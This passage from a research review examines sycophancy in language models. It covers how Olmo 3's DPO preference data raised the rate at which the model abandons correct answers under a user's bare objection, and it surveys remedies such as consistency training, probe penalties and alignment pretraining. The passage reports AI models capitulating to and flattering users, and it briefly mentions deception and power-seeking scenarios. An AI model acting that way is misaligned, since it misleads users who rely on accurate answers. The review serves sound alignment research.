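If a few bad examples caused the rise, a developer could delete them. Blank and colleagues tried a method that scores each pair by how closely the difference between its two responses, measured in the model's activations, matches the change that DPO makes. Other researchers had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour by removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs. When Blank and colleagues removed 60,000 pairs, capitulation hardly changed.

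The team also tried the reverse, training on the 25,000 pairs expected to encourage capitulation most. With Olmo 3's own training settings, these pairs had no more effect than 25,000 random ones. The number of pairs mattered much more. Students capitulated 14.3% of the time after training on 10,000 random Qwen pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33% after 100,000. The influence seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, so a filter would have to remove most of the data.

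Searches for sycophancy miss this signal, perhaps partly because text that matches the general idea of sycophancy is the wrong thing to look for. Telling the SFT model that it was extremely sycophantic and always agreed with users raised its capitulation by only 0.8 percentage points, while telling it that it yielded to social pressure raised capitulation by 16 points.

Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers with similar capitulation rates, or letting a judge pick answers from a large pool of models. Training on only the GPT-4.1-judged half of Olmo 3's pairs gave a capitulation rate of 21.1%, well below 38.1% but still above the SFT checkpoint's rate. MMLU accuracy was almost the same as after training on the Qwen pairs.

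### Why another team measured a much smaller rise

Yang and colleagues tested the same Olmo 3 checkpoints with SycEval and found that DPO raised the score by only 3.3 percentage points. The two tests differ in several ways:

| | Blank and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 from MMLU that every model in the study answered correctly | 500 maths and 500 medical questions, scored where the checkpoint was first correct |
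| User's objection | names no other answer | always names a wrong answer |
| Timing | after the model's answer | half after it, half before the question |
| Model's reply | one letter | free text, marked by another model |
| Olmo 3, SFT to DPO | 12.5% to 31.6% | 60.5% to 63.8% |
| Tülu 3, SFT to DPO | 11.4% to 7.0% | 50.9% to 45.1% |

The most important difference is probably whether the user names another answer. "Are you sure?" leaves the model to find an alternative, while SycEval always supplies one. Blank and colleagues also tested six objections that name a wrong option. The SFT checkpoint gave in to them 97.5% of the time and the DPO checkpoint 96.7%. If they had used only these objections, they would have found no rise. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that models give up even firmly held answers when the objection names an alternative.

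That can't be the whole explanation, because SycEval's score was about 60% after SFT, which left plenty of room to rise. The score also counts deference, so capitulation could have risen more than the score did. The MMLU questions were also unusually easy, since only 7% of the full test met the team's condition. The SFT model probably seldom dropped its answers to them after a bare objection, which left DPO more room to increase the rate.

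A third test found a change in the opposite direction. On the moral questions used by Huang and Cai, the finished Instruct version of Olmo 3 7B capitulated less than the base model, by about 15 percentage points at most. Those questions have only two possible verdicts, so any objection implies a specific alternative, much as SycEval's objections name one. DPO may therefore have made Olmo 3 more responsive to bare doubt without making it much more responsive to a specific wrong answer. Researchers could check this by using the 11 bare objections with SycEval's questions.

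Both teams found that capitulation fell after DPO in the official Tülu 3, so DPO does not raise it in every model. Whether it rises or falls depends on the answers in the preference pairs.

### Whether human raters are to blame

Nearly all of Olmo 3's preference labels came from a rule or GPT-4.1, so the extra capitulation can't come from human raters of this data favouring answers that agreed with them. Blank and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1's choices also increased capitulation because it tends to pick answers from larger and more capable models, which often capitulate more.

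Human raters may have contributed indirectly, through Qwen3-32B's own post-training. The experiment also provides little evidence about products trained on users' ratings. But it shows that developers can make a model more sycophantic just by choosing a strong teacher and a weak one, without anyone preferring a sycophantic answer.

### Changing the fine-tuning examples

Wei and colleagues published the best-known remedy at the SFT stage in 2023. They took public language tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and turned each item into a true or false claim. An invented user agreed or disagreed with the claim, regardless of whether it was true, and the example answer was always correct. A short round of fine-tuning on these examples made Google's tuned PaLM models less likely to follow users' opinions on other kinds of question.

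The team first removed claims that the model could not judge correctly on its own. If a model doesn't know whether a claim is true, it can't learn from that example that the truth is independent of the user's opinion, and it might learn to guess instead. The remedy therefore depends on what the model already knows, so it may help less with obscure subjects, where users can most easily sway a model.

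Training on these examples could also teach a model to ignore users who are right. The user's opinion carries no information in the examples, so the model does best to ignore it. But real users are often right, and a model that had learned to ignore every opinion would keep its mistakes when users corrected them. This would look like an improvement on tests that count only how often a model abandons correct answers.

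SycEval can detect the problem because it objects to wrong answers as well as right ones, and supplies the right answer when the model's is wrong. It calls the share of wrong answers that the model then corrects "progressive sycophancy", although users usually want a model to accept a valid correction. A remedy that lowers both this share and the share of right answers that the model abandons has made the model less responsive in general.

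In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), Wei Chen and others reported that ordinary SFT against capitulation tended to damage a model's general abilities. They instead identified the modules that most affected capitulation, less than 5% of the network's total, and trained only those. This reduced capitulation at least as well, with little or no loss of general abilities.

Consistency training uses no outside teacher. Alex Irpan and others at Google DeepMind described it in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). The model answers a plain question, then is trained to give the same answer when the prompt also contains the user's suggestion. A second version trains the model to match its internal activations on the plain question rather than its answer. Both versions reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash by about the same amount.

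The example answers come from the model being trained, so they can't pass on another model's habits or state facts that only a larger model has stored. But the method treats the user's suggestion as irrelevant, so if the plain answer is wrong and the suggestion is right, it trains the model to repeat its own error.

Another approach keeps the sycophantic examples but changes what the weights learn from them. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones while adding a sycophancy direction to its activations. The added direction pushes the model towards the sycophantic answers, so the weights have less to learn. Once the researchers remove the direction, the model can be less sycophantic than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. This could help developers who suspect that a dataset is too agreeable but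 can't tell which examples to delete. However, the method requires a direction that captures the right behaviour.

### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman changed the reward instead of the examples in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a probe to recognise sycophantic answers from the internal activations of a reward model. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward:

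$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,q(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is the sycophancy score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Optimising for the new reward made several open models less sycophantic. The method needs no new human ratings, because the reward model's activations already distinguish sycophantic answers from others.

The penalty's strength, $\lambda$, is hard to choose. In an invented example, a user is wrong, and the reward model gives 1.0 to an answer that agrees and 0.5 to one that corrects the user. The probe scores them 0.9 and 0.1. With $\lambda$ at 1, subtracting the probe scores leaves rewards of 0.1 and 0.4, so the correction gets the higher reward. Now suppose the user is right, and the reward model gives 1.5 to agreement and 0.2 to disagreement, with the same probe scores. With $\lambda$ at 1, agreement gets the higher reward, 0.6 against 0.1. With $\lambda$ at 2, agreement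 gets −0.3 and disagreement gets 0, so training would teach the model to contradict a user who is right.

The findings on Olmo 3 suggest that a penalty could also miss the problem. When one of two answers endorsed a false belief, that answer won only 10.6% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a disadvantage of about 2.1 in reward, so the data already penalised visible agreement with errors more heavily than the example does, yet capitulation more than doubled. Some of that disadvantage probably reflects other faults in the losing answers, but a penalty on single answers would have had little sycophancy left to correct. Developers might need to include conversations in which the user objects, and apply the penalty there.

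### Adding documents about AI to pretraining

A developer can also try to shape the assistant's character before training the model on any example conversations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a theory that a model learns many characters from its corpus, and that post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. If so, text in the corpus about how AI systems behave could influence that character.

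Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text filtered with a blocklist, which removed most discussion of AI and took out about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, such as news articles and stories, which showed AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations for one model and well for the other.

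The team then asked each base model to choose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 scenarios. They had written documents about the situations in 2,671 of these and kept the rest for checking whether the effect carried over:

| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
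| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI, and it also helped in scenarios without matching documents. The scenarios cover deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and other topics, so the averages can't show how much sycophancy changed. Choosing between two described actions is also much easier than holding firm in a conversation.

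Much of the effect survived post-training. Tice and colleagues gave every model Olmo 3's SFT data and a similar round of DPO. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action in 34% of the scenarios with matching documents, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model that had read about bad behaviour also ended up better than the ordinary one. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

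With the documents added, the average score across seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%. When they were added throughout training, accuracy on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%. Each version had only one training run, so chance could account for part of these drops. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training kept most of the benefit. After post-training, that model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout.

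These models would suit a direct test of sycophancy because their preference data follow the same recipe that raised capitulation in Olmo 3. Researchers could test them with Blank and colleagues' objections before and after DPO to see whether the documents had made the models more resistant.

Other experiments suggest the effect may be weaker. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on additional documents between pretraining and SFT. The documents described AI dispatchers that assign ships' crews by a fixed charter of fairness rules, even when another crew would be cheaper. The study then fine-tuned the largest model on 8,192 examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. Later, when the fair crew was not the cheapest, the model still chose it 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples (2%)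 to favour the cheapest crew over the fair one reduced this to 13%.

In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Asking a model whether it would correct a mistaken user may therefore reveal little about whether it does.

One hope for this method is that training on documents generalises better than fine-tuning on examples. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) sets out to test this for compassion towards animals. Baines and colleagues found only limited generalisation. When fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The benefit was smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing an AI following them.

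The two teams' results are compatible if the effect of documents lasts when later training doesn't cover the same subject, but weakens when later examples contradict them. Olmo 3's safety examples mostly concern dangerous requests and abuse, so they seldom cover the dilemmas in Tice and colleagues' documents. But every example conversation shows how an assistant treats its user, so all of them are relevant to sycophancy. If even a few per cent of SFT answers go along with a user's mistake, they could outweigh a much larger set of documents about honest assistants.

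Evidence on later stages is also mixed. According to Baines and colleagues' review of earlier work, researchers at Anthropic found that such effects can persist through reinforcement learning, while researchers at OpenAI found that they tend to disappear when a model learns to reason. The review also describes an experiment by Cho and others in which documents about an AI's principles helped in several settings, but helped less after SFT when the model had to resist active pressure. A model faces that kind of pressure whenever a user objects to a correct answer.
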